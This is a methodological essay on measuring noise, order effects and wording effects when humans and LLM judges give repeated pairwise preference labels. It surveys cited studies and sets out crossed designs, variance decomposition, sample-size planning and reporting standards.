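Improving an option in small steps only works if the labeler can answer many versions of the same question. A language model normally starts each query with no memory of the last, so a researcher can ask it the same question fifty times. People remember their earlier answers, learn as they work and get tired. A person's second answer is therefore not an independent draw from the same choice probability, which complicates every metric that uses repeated answers to estimate noise.

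### What a second answer measures

Memory lowers a person's repeat disagreement below 2p(1 − p). If the person recalls the earlier answer with probability m and repeats it, the disagreement is

(1 − m) × 2p(1 − p)

For the noisy labeler, a 50% chance of recall cuts the repeat disagreement from 42% to 21%, the same rate as a labeler with no recall that picks its favorite 88% of the time. Memory also hides framing effects, because a labeler who remembers preferring the answer about starch will pick it again in either slot. If recall is equally likely whether or not the options swap places, the excess disagreement shrinks to (1 − m)(p − q)².

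Learning changes p, the probability that a labeler picks X. Suppose p is 0.6 at first and 0.9 after the labeler has seen many more pairs. An early answer and a late one disagree 42% of the time, while two late answers disagree 18% of the time. Of the 42 points, 33 are the average of the early and late noise rates and 9 come from the change in p. A frame that moved p equally far would also add 9 points. If everyone sees X first in one session and Y first in the next, the researcher can't tell learning from an order effect.

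A tired labeler becomes less stable if they start guessing, but perfectly stable if they always click on the first response, like the first-slot labeler.

### Repeated choices between gambles

Economists have studied repeated choices for more than 70 years, partly because many of their theories implied that people would always choose the same way unless they were indifferent. *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data* (Hey and Orme, 1994) compared several such theories by asking people the same 100 pairwise choice questions on two occasions. In experiments like this, 15% to 30% of choices commonly change when the question is repeated.

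Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn (2024), in *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value*, tracked how that rate changes over time. In their first experiment, people chose between two gambles in each of 50 pairs, four times per pair, and one random choice determined their bonus. The team excluded 11 of the 166 participants because they didn't reliably avoid clearly worse gambles. Among the rest, two answers to the same question matched 80.7% of the time. If every pair were equally hard, that would mean people picked their favorite gamble 89% of the time. In the second experiment, 28 people answered each question 12 times over three days, and their answers matched 76.0% of the time.

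Agreement rose with practice and fell as more rounds separated the two answers. Fading memory or changing preferences could explain the fall. Memory probably matters less here than for text, because dozens of gambles built from the same four sums are hard to tell apart.

In the first experiment, people became more consistent as the rounds went on, but they chose the gamble with the higher average payout less often and increasingly chose the one less likely to give the lowest payout. Similarly, a preference labeler who settled on "pick the longer answer" would become more consistent without becoming more accurate.

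Hey (2001), in *Does Repetition Improve Consistency?*, found that repetition made some people's choices less noisy, while others' stayed noisy. Average consistency in that study was 89.8%, but this was measured only between adjacent rounds, where agreement tends to be highest.

The evidence that repeated choices are otherwise independent is fairly good. Spicer and colleagues repeated some rounds with the questions in the same order and others in a different order. The order made no difference, so the preceding questions don't seem to cause the inconsistency. In *Conditional Independence in a Binary Choice Experiment*, Wilcox tested whether one answer depends on others once a person's choice probabilities are fixed, and could not reject independence.

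People might also vary their answers on purpose. Someone who alternates between two options will disagree with themselves every time, while someone who chooses at random will do so half the time. Agranov and Ortoleva showed 80 people ten pairs of gambles three times each and argued that the changes in their answers were deliberate. *Why Is Choice Stochastic?* (Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzes those data, adds three new experiments and finds that most inconsistency is ordinary noise when people are nearly indifferent. When people could choose a random mixture of two gambles, the mixtures they chose did not match the proportions in their own repeated answers. In an experiment where they could pay for a coin flip to decide, people chose to do so only 4.5% of the time, and 165 of the 221 participants never did.

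Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also avoided the circular measures of the quality gap used in some studies of LLM judges. They estimated each person's tastes from 20 pairs, then used those estimates to predict which of 37 other pairs the person would answer inconsistently. People were less consistent on pairs where the estimates put them close to indifference, so the link between narrow gaps and flips holds for both humans and models.

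### Annotators who label the same text twice

Researchers who work on language data rarely ask the same person to label an item twice. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers and found 56 that reported how often annotators agreed with themselves. Fifteen of those did not make clear how long the annotators waited before relabeling, and most of the others repeated items within a single session, when memory is strongest. Abercrombie and colleagues cite two studies, one comparing intervals from minutes to days and the other from a week to a month, that both found consistency fell as the interval grew. A longer wait weakens memory but gives people more time to change their minds, so no interval measures labeling noise alone.

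For their own experiment, Abercrombie and colleagues chose two weeks. Sixteen crowdworkers labeled 50 items in each of four tasks, then labeled them again.

| Task | Permitted labels | Same person, two weeks apart | Two different people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the text offensive? | 2 | 74.4% | 68.3% |
| Is the sentiment positive, negative or objective? | 3 | 69.2% | 63.6% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 3 | 72.6% | 58.6% |
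| Does the expression refer to something? | 2 | 80.5% | 76.2% |
| Overall | | 74.2% | 66.7% |

The team selected items on which the original annotators had disagreed, so these rates are probably lower than they would be for typical text. But only 16 of the 30 people who started finished both rounds, and they may be more careful than average. Abercrombie and colleagues suggest that the offensiveness and reference items were easier. The number of permitted labels could also explain part of the difference, since a random labeler repeats a label more often when choosing from two than from three.

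The last two columns allow us to separate differences between people from noise, using the same subtraction as for frame effects. Two people disagree on 33.3% of items, and one person disagrees with their own earlier label on 25.8%, so only about 7.5 points of the disagreement between people come from differences between them. That may be an underestimate, because the subtraction counts any real change of mind over the two weeks as noise.

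Some label changes that look like noise have a pattern. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and assign each segment one of seven functions, in several runs months apart. The expert divided the texts in much the same places each time, but the labels differed because much the same sequence started one step apart. A flip rate would count every shifted label as a separate error, although one different decision at the start might explain many of them.

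Researchers can also use self-agreement to measure how much annotators learn. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), annotators labeled the same texts before and after their main task. Low self-agreement in that design may be a sign of progress.

### Repeated preferences between AI responses

Direct evidence on preference labels is scarce. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of responses to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Only one response in each pair drew on personal information about them. Ten participants returned three days later and judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68.0% of the time.

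| Original answer | Same response preferred again |
|---|---|
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 (73.9%) |
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 (58.6%) |
| All | 51 of 75 (68.0%) |

The scale had five answers, two for each response and one for "about the same", so a random labeler would favor the same response again 40% of the time. The research team concluded that slight preferences were too unreliable and kept only 291 strong ones for its experiments. A wider quality gap should produce a difference in this direction, but the evidence is weak. Even if every comparison were independent, chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in six, and all the data came from ten people.

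A model could predict these labels with better than 73.9% accuracy, because the limit for a perfect predictor is set by the modal flip rate, which is smaller than the repeat disagreement. If the labels were forced choices, a model that always knew each person's usual answer would be right about 85% of the time. The team's reward model predicted 72.8% of the strong preferences, so it is further from the limit than a comparison with 73.9% would make it seem.

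### Order effects in human comparisons

Human preference data sometimes favor one response position. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports a 5.1% difference in favor of the second response, while the code labels in its successor, HelpSteer3, favored the first. *HelpSteer2-Preference* suggests that annotators remember the response they read last more vividly, or that stronger models wrote more of the second responses. An overall preference for one position can't distinguish these explanations.

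Showing people both orders is more informative. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a multilingual comparison of human and LLM evaluators, duplicated 10% of its pairs with the options swapped. Human verdicts stayed the same more than 90% of the time on average. The average shift in choice probability can't exceed the rate of disagreement between the two orders, so order shifted these probabilities by less than 10 percentage points on average, unless people's memory of their earlier verdicts hid some of the effect.

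Evaluators in PARIKSHA agreed with themselves more after a swap than participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did on repeated pairs. A swap can only add to the disagreement, so the materials or procedures must differ. The PARIKSHA pairs may have had wider quality gaps. Its evaluators could also decline to choose, and they picked a winner in only 53% of cases when both responses contained invented facts. Someone who often answers "neither" will look consistent. Memory would also raise self-agreement if the same person saw both copies in quick succession.

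Without identical repeats, noise can look like an order effect. In the human experiment in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023), crowdworkers judged 15 pairs of outputs for each instruction, then the same 15 with the outputs in each pair swapped. The researchers divided the number of biased pairs by 15. If a biased pair is one where the worker picks the same slot both times, the coin would score 25% for each slot and the noisy labeler 21% for each, even though neither is biased.

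*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) combined the two tests in its study of response similarity by showing some pairs again after a delay, in reverse order. Every rating was within one point of the original on a five-point scale. This result is reassuring, but the criterion is lenient, since a random rater would come within one point 52% of the time. If the ratings had changed more, this design could not have shown whether the order or the delay was responsible.

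Seeing both frames can also change how people answer. They may recognize the pair, guess what the experiment is about and try to be consistent. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, note that the order in which people see the frames may also affect their choices. Showing each person only one frame avoids both problems, but then researchers can't observe whether an individual's answer changes with the frame.

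### Inferring who follows the frame

Goldin and Reck developed a method for such data, which the *Journal of Political Economy* published in 2020. It rests on four assumptions:

- The frame does not change which option a person actually prefers.
- Which frame a person sees is unrelated to how they would choose, as random assignment ensures.
- Anyone who would choose the same option under both frames prefers that option.
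- The frame pushes everyone it affects in the same direction. This is called frame monotonicity.

Suppose the frame is option order, and it can only push people toward the first slot. Then anyone who picks X when it is second has chosen against the frame, and would also have picked X if it were first. Anyone who picks Y when X is first would likewise always pick Y. If s₁ is the share choosing X when it is first and s₂ the share choosing it when it is second, the population divides into three groups:

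always X = s₂

never X = 1 − s₁

follows the frame = s₁ − s₂

If 60% of people choose X when it is first and 40% when it is second, then 40% always choose X, 40% never do and 20% follow the frame. The consistent choosers make up 80% of the population, and half of them prefer X. Goldin and Reck give the example of a company that asks customers for permission to use their data. If 40% agree when they must opt in and 65% when they must opt out, then 40% always agree, 35% never do and 25% accept the default. Of the consistent customers, 53% prefer to share their data.

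The method also shows that randomizing the order can understate the preference of consistent labelers. Suppose 80% choose X when it is first and 50% when it is second. Averaging the two gives 65%, but among consistent labelers X wins 50 to 20, or 71%. The labelers who follow the frame pull the average toward one half. Goldin and Reck make the same point about referendums whose wording affects the vote.

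The preferences of people who follow the frame are unknown, so the share of the whole population that prefers X could be anywhere between s₂ and s₁. It is risky to assume that these people resemble the consistent choosers. They may follow the frame because they care too little about the choice to make the effort of deciding, and people who care more may have different preferences. When Goldin and Reck applied their methods to a company pension plan, employees whose enrollment depended on the default were more likely than consistent choosers to prefer being enrolled.

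### Where the method fails

Frame monotonicity is a strong assumption for option order, since some people may favor the response they read first and others the one they read last. Suppose 60% of people always choose the first response and 40% always choose the second. Then 60% choose X when it is first and 40% choose it when it is second, as before, although nobody has a consistent preference.

Goldin and Reck give wider limits for cases in which monotonicity fails. The share preferring X is then at least s₁ + s₂ − 1 and at most s₁ + s₂, with both limits kept between 0 and 100%. If s₁ and s₂ are 60% and 40%, the limits are 0 and 100%, so the data don't narrow the range. If they are 90% and 80%, at least 70% must prefer X. The wider limits are therefore most useful for pairs with a clear favorite.

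Random choice causes a different failure. Suppose every labeler chooses at random, picking X half the time in either order. X's share is then 50% in both orders, so the formulas estimate that 50% of labelers always choose X, 50% never do, and nobody follows the frame. The method classes every labeler as fully consistent, although none has a preference and half would change their answer if asked again.

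The method assumes that each person has one fixed answer for each frame. Under this assumption, a quarter of the coin-flippers would choose X in both orders, a quarter Y in both, a quarter the first slot and a quarter the second. The last group breaks monotonicity. The wider limits are still correct, because shares of 50% and 50% again allow anything from 0 to 100%. But a researcher who assumes monotonicity cannot tell from the data that it fails. Noise causes the same problem when there is a real preference. If everyone prefers X but picks it only 70% of the time in either order, the formulas imply that 70% of people always choose X and 30% never do.

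Repeated answers from the same person can separate these cases. The four populations below all produce the shares of 60% and 40%.

| Population | Changed when the same question is repeated | Changed after a swap |
|---|---|---|
| 40% always X, 40% always Y, 20% always first slot | 0% | 20% |
| 60% always first slot, 40% always second slot | 0% | 100% |
| 24% always X, 24% always Y, 36% always first slot, 16% always second slot | 0% | 52% |
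| Everyone picks X 60% of the time when it is first and 40% when it is second | 48% | 52% |

Swapping the order can't by itself distinguish the last two populations, because both change 52% of their answers. Only repeating the identical question shows that people in one have fixed habits, while people in the other answer noisily and are slightly affected by order.

Repeated questions also show how much of a group's disagreement comes from individuals changing their answers. If half of the answers favor X and labelers contradict their own earlier answers at a rate d, the share of the variation that comes from differences between people is 1 − 2d. This share is 100% if nobody changes their answer, 50% if d is 25%, and zero if everyone picks at random. But people who pick at random and then recall and repeat half of their earlier answers also contradict themselves 25% of the time, so memory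 can make people with no preferences look as if some of them have firm ones.

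## Designing and reporting a measurement

Because a language model doesn't remember its earlier answers, one experiment can measure the effects of order, wording and noise together.

### The crossed design

In a crossed design, the labeler judges every item several times in each combination of order and wording. The smallest useful version has two orders, two wordings and two calls per combination, or eight calls per item. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with two orders, 48 wordings and four calls per combination, or 384 calls per item at each temperature.

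Suppose a labeler picks X with these probabilities on one pair:

| | X first | Y first |
|---|---|---|
| Wording 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Wording 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Two answers about this pair can come from the same prompt or from prompts that differ in order, wording or both.

| What changes between the two answers | Disagreement | Excess over repetition | Sources behind the excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31% | none | none |
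| Order | 51% | 20% | order, interaction |
| Wording | 44% | 13% | wording, interaction |
| Both | 56% | 25% | order, wording |

The interaction is the part of the order effect that depends on the wording. Here, a swap shifts the choice probability by 20 points under wording 1 and by 60 under wording 2. Testing order under only one wording would give an excess of 4% with wording 1 or 36% with wording 2.

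With two wordings, each excess is twice the sum of the two sources in its row, so we can solve for all three sources. Order contributes (20 + 25 − 13)/4 = 8 points, wording 4.5 and the interaction 2. Adding the 31 points of repeat noise gives 45.5%, which is how often two answers disagree if each comes from a randomly chosen version of the prompt. Feng and colleagues prove that the total divides this way for any number of wordings and any set of possible answers, including ties and unreadable outputs. In their comparison of four judges, repeat noise made up 76% of the total for Qwen3.6 and 88% for GPT-OSS, while order was the largest source for Gemma 3 27B and Claude Haiku 4.5.

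Too few calls can make noise look like a wording effect. The noisy labeler picks X 70% of the time under every wording, but with only a few calls, the observed share will differ between wordings by chance. With six wordings, both orders and two calls per combination, a naive calculation gives an average wording component of 8.75 points when the true value is zero. Counting agreement only between different calls, not between a call and itself, corrects this.

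Feng and colleagues checked this by sending identical prompts under different labels, as if they were different wordings. The naive estimate for Qwen was 4.1 points, and the corrected one was −0.5. In a separate comparison, Qwen3.6 looked more sensitive to wording than Gemma 3 (2.5 points against 1.9), but the correction reversed the ranking (0.5 against 1.8). A control with identical prompts takes few resources, and any team can run it on its own software.

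The labeler should be tested at the temperature at which it will be used. When Feng and colleagues lowered the temperature from 1 to 0, Qwen's repeat noise fell from 35 points to less than 1, but its wording component rose from 1.1 points to 5.4. Lowering the temperature to 0 can turn a small difference between wordings into a complete reversal. For example, a labeler that picks X 60% of the time under one wording and 40% under another when sampling will, at temperature 0, always pick X under the first and Y under the second.

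### Variance components and intraclass correlation

Psychologists developed generalizability theory in the 1970s to divide the variation in test scores among its sources, such as the person tested, the question and the rater. Researchers now apply it to LLM judges. They treat each score as a sum of effects and estimate the variance of each effect, then predict the error of a planned study. For one judge at one temperature, with N items, V wordings and R calls per prompt, a simplified version of the prediction is

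variance of the average = item/N + wording/V + (item × wording)/(NV) + noise/(NVR)

Each word stands for the variance from that source. More items shrink every term except the wording term. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, simulated the consequence with data from Chatbot Arena. At 2,000 matches, ordinary 95% confidence intervals computed from one judge and one wording contained the average over all judges and wordings only 78% of the time. Coverage was higher at 100 matches, because the additional data narrowed the interval around the result of one arbitrary setup. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows that extra items also can't reduce the variance that arises when judges favor different systems, and that a study with one call per prompt can't calculate its own noise.

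In Messing's analysis of 141 responses from a safety benchmark, repeat noise was large for individual verdicts but mostly canceled out in the average score, as it did in Ayyagari's rankings. It contributed less than 0.5% of the variance of the average score, while the choice of judge contributed 43.8%.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the simplest summary of this kind. It is the share of the total variance that comes from real differences between items:

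ICC = item variance / (item variance + noise variance)

Repetition reduces only the noise, so it helps less when the ICC is higher. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) reports ICCs from 0.59 to 0.95 for models on a coding benchmark. Unlimited repetition would cut the variance of the average score by 41% at an ICC of 0.59 and by 5% at 0.95.

Yes-or-no answers make the ICC hard to interpret because it depends on how the researcher codes them. Suppose the noisy labeler judges many pairs and X is the better option in half of them. It picks X with probability 0.7 on those pairs and 0.3 on the others, which gives an item variance of 0.04, a total variance of 0.25 and an ICC of 0.16. If the researcher instead records whether the labeler picked the better option, the probability is 0.7 on every pair and the ICC is zero. The labeler's answers are the same either way, and its repeat disagreement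 is still 42%. Yagubyan avoids this problem by computing the ICC from the judges' scores out of ten, so that ICC describes the scores and not the preference verdicts.

The noise in a yes-or-no answer also depends on the answer's probability, whereas the standard model assumes equal noise variance everywhere. The variance is 0.25 for a labeler that picks X half the time and 0.01 for one that picks X 99% of the time. One solution is to work in log-odds. When Messing did this for a multiple-choice test, the share from items fell only from 72% to 71%, but the share from wording rose from 2.7% to 6.1%. The standard model may therefore identify the largest source correctly and still misjudge a small one. Feng and colleagues' method avoids the equal-variance assumption by working directly with the probabilities of each verdict.

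Identical repeats are uninformative for a deterministic labeler because they always give a perfect reliability score. In a pilot for *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), a judge scored 20 responses twice and gave the same scores both times. The resulting reliability of 1.000 had nothing to do with the quality of its judgments. Varying the wording still gave useful information. In simulations with three wordings and a deterministic judge, the average reliability was 0.865, although estimates ranged from 0.667 to 0.988 after excluding the most extreme 10%.

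### How many items a small effect needs

The leaning labeler, which picks X 90% of the time under one frame and 80% under the other, has an excess disagreement of only 1%.

The table shows how many items a study needs for an 80% chance of finding an effect at the usual 5% significance level. The first method uses six calls per item, with separate calls for each comparison. The second makes two calls under each frame and compares every pair of calls. The last makes one call under each frame and measures the signed shift, the change in the share of answers for X.

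| Choice probabilities | Excess | Items, separate calls | Items, two calls per frame | Items, signed shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.8 | 1% | 22,000 | 4,200 | 200 |
| 0.9 and 0.7 | 4% | 1,600 | 470 | 60 |
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 16% | 110 | 60 | 20 |

Detecting the smallest effect takes about 200 items with the signed shift and between 4,200 and 22,000 with the excess, because the effect is a difference of 10 points in the signed shift but only one point in the excess. The number of items required falls quickly as the effect grows.

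The signed shift, like a position preference score, can't reveal effects that cancel across items, however large the sample. A researcher who expects opposite effects on different groups of items, such as writing and code, can run the signed test on each group separately, but should choose the groups before looking at the results.

Extra calls help the excess test more than extra items do. With ten calls per frame instead of two, the test needs about 180 items instead of 4,200, and the total number of calls falls from about 17,000 to 3,700. This agrees with a theorem by Feng and colleagues that the smallest detectable wording effect shrinks in proportion to the number of calls per prompt but only with the square root of the number of items. Their result concerns a fixed set of items and wordings, so a study of 180 pairs may measure those pairs precisely and still provide little evidence about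 others.

### The price of JudgeSense's statistical rules

JudgeSense, which measures how much rewording the instruction reduces a judge's agreement with itself, has unusually explicit rules for handling uncertainty. Bellibatlu and colleagues compute confidence intervals by drawing items at random with replacement 2,000 times and recalculating the loss in agreement each time. They keep all of an item's answers together because answers about the same pair are not independent. The resulting intervals are wider than those that treat each answer as separate, but they reflect the uncertainty better. Items can also be related. The 250 relevance items, for example, come from only 50 search topics. The team repeated the analysis with topics and other sources as the resampling unit, and no conclusion changed.

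Grouping the 25 judges by vendor made the standard errors about 1.4 to 1.6 times larger, and two of the four tasks no longer passed the test for a meaningful effect. The drawback is that the standard errors are now estimated from no more than eight groups. Grouping doesn't change the average, so a vendor with seven judges still has seven times the influence of a vendor with one. Judges from different vendors may also share weaknesses. The team cites Kohli's estimate that nine leading judges from seven model families provide only about two independent votes' worth of information.

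The most debatable rule is not to interpret any result when a judge's repeat agreement is below 0.90. Bellibatlu and colleagues argue that noise pulls the measured loss toward zero and makes an unstable judge look insensitive to wording. This is consistent with what happened to Qwen when Feng and colleagues raised its temperature. But the rule uses part of the quantity being measured to decide which results to keep. Including the 11 excluded combinations of judge and task would lower the average loss on coherence from 0.181 to 0.158 and raise the loss on relevance from 0.034 to 0.039.

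The rule also excludes most labelers in ordinary use. Repeat agreement of 0.90 on two-answer questions means that a labeler picks the answer it prefers about 95% of the time on every pair. Yagubyan's judges, run with sampling on and answers in random order, disagreed with themselves at least 18% of the time. The people who relabeled texts for Abercrombie and colleagues agreed with themselves only 74% of the time. For labelers like these, reporting the excess with a wide interval would be better than reporting nothing.

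JudgeSense also gives each result a minimum detectable effect, the loss that a test on that many items would detect 80% of the time. It equals about 2.8 standard errors. Of the 87 readable results, 36 fall below their minimum: 13 of 20 on preference, 13 of 24 on relevance, 10 of 24 on factuality and none on coherence. JudgeSense calls these 36 results uninformative, which is too strong, because at least 17 of them are statistically significant (68 of the 87 results are significant, and only 51 reach their minimum). The significant ones are evidence that wording has some effect, but they probably overstate its size, because in a small study only the larger estimates reach significance.

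In JudgeSense, Bellibatlu and colleagues treat a loss below 0.02 as too small to matter, while Lukassen and colleagues, who compared typed decision models with LLM judges, use 0.05. JudgeSense tests whether the average loss across judges exceeds 0.02, and Lukassen and colleagues test whether the whole interval for a single judge is above 0.05. For a judge that always gives the same verdict on the same prompt, the thresholds mean 2 and 5 reversed verdicts per 100. For a noisy judge, the units can differ. JudgeSense's loss is then the squared shift, so 0.02 corresponds to a shift of 14 points on every item. In Lukassen and colleagues' swap test, 0.05 corresponds to 22 points. In their other tests, which repeat only the original prompt, a shift of 5 points reaches the threshold if the judge is consistent on that prompt.

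Both thresholds are judgment calls. Bellibatlu and colleagues disclose that they chose theirs after seeing the first judge's results. Lukassen and colleagues also report their counts for thresholds of 0.02 and 0.10, which lets readers apply their own standard.

### Artifacts that create or hide flips

Unreadable answers can look like unstable judgment. In a pilot by Ayyagari, about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers had no readable verdict. The judge sometimes reached its limit of 4,096 tokens before giving the verdict at the end, probably because it got stuck repeating itself. Requiring a fixed output format with a separate verdict field almost eliminated the problem. Counting every unreadable answer as a disagreement would make a perfectly steady labeler with a 24% failure rate seem to disagree with itself 42% of the time, the same rate as the noisy labeler. Dropping the unreadable answers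 is safer, but it understates the flip rate if they are more common on hard pairs.

These failures can also create a wording effect. In Messing's multiple-choice test, one of the five wordings left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and the token limit cut off many of the responses. Messing excluded that wording. Scoring the truncated responses as wrong would have raised wording's share of the variance from 2.7% to 70%.

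Refusals need a separate count, because a judge that declines to answer has not given conflicting verdicts. Counting refusals as a third answer would give a perfect score to a judge that refuses everything, and dropping them leaves only the items the judge answered. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined about a quarter of JudgeSense's medical relevance prompts. Bellibatlu and colleagues also calculated that its agreement across wordings could be anywhere from 0.486 to 0.746, depending on how it would have answered those prompts.

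Cached responses can create an apparent framing effect by making a labeler look more consistent than it is. If the provider returns a stored answer for half of the repeated prompts, the noisy labeler's repeat disagreement falls from 42% to 21%. A swapped or reworded prompt is new text, so its disagreement with the original stays at 42%. Subtracting the repeat disagreement then leaves an excess of 21 percentage points, even though the labeler has no framing effect. Ayyagari recommends turning off caching where the provider allows it. Adding a random string to each prompt also works, but it changes the prompt slightly.

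Wrong decoding settings can hide a wording effect. In a pilot that Bellibatlu and colleagues discarded, a misconfigured setting lowered repeat agreement to 0.864, and the extra noise masked the effect entirely. The software that runs the judge can also distort the measurement. The team tested Claude Haiku 4.5 through an agent harness, a program that sent it items in batches of 50 and gave no control over temperature. Its repeat agreement on coherence fell from 0.998 to 0.684, and its loss from rewording fell from 0.206 to 0.124. Anyone who saw only the loss would wrongly conclude that the harness had made the judge more stable.

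If the correct answer is always in the same position, a judge that favors that position looks accurate, as in the withdrawn version of JudgeSense. The data that Ye and colleagues released have the same flaw, which is why Lukassen and colleagues shuffled the order. Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend scoring simple rules that involve no judgment, such as choosing the longer option. On their current benchmark, that rule is right 48.2% of the time on relevance and 50.8% on preference. A rule that scored well above 50% would reveal a shortcut that a judge could also use.

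### What a report should state

Flip rates from two labelers are comparable only if both labelers saw the same pairs, in the same orders and wordings, under the same counting rules. A report that allows this comparison should state:

- the labeler's exact version, temperature, reasoning budget and surrounding software, and whether caching was off
- where the pairs came from and how far apart the options are in quality, measured without using the labeler's own verdicts
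- the full text of every wording, the number of calls per prompt, and whether every item appeared in both orders
- the rules for ties, refusals and unreadable answers, with a count of each under every frame
- the disagreement between frames and the repeat disagreement under each frame, with formulas, because "flip rate" has several meanings
- the signed shift and its direction, alongside the excess disagreement
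- confidence intervals, the unit of resampling, the smallest effect the study could detect, and when the team chose its threshold
- the individual answers, so that other researchers can apply different rules
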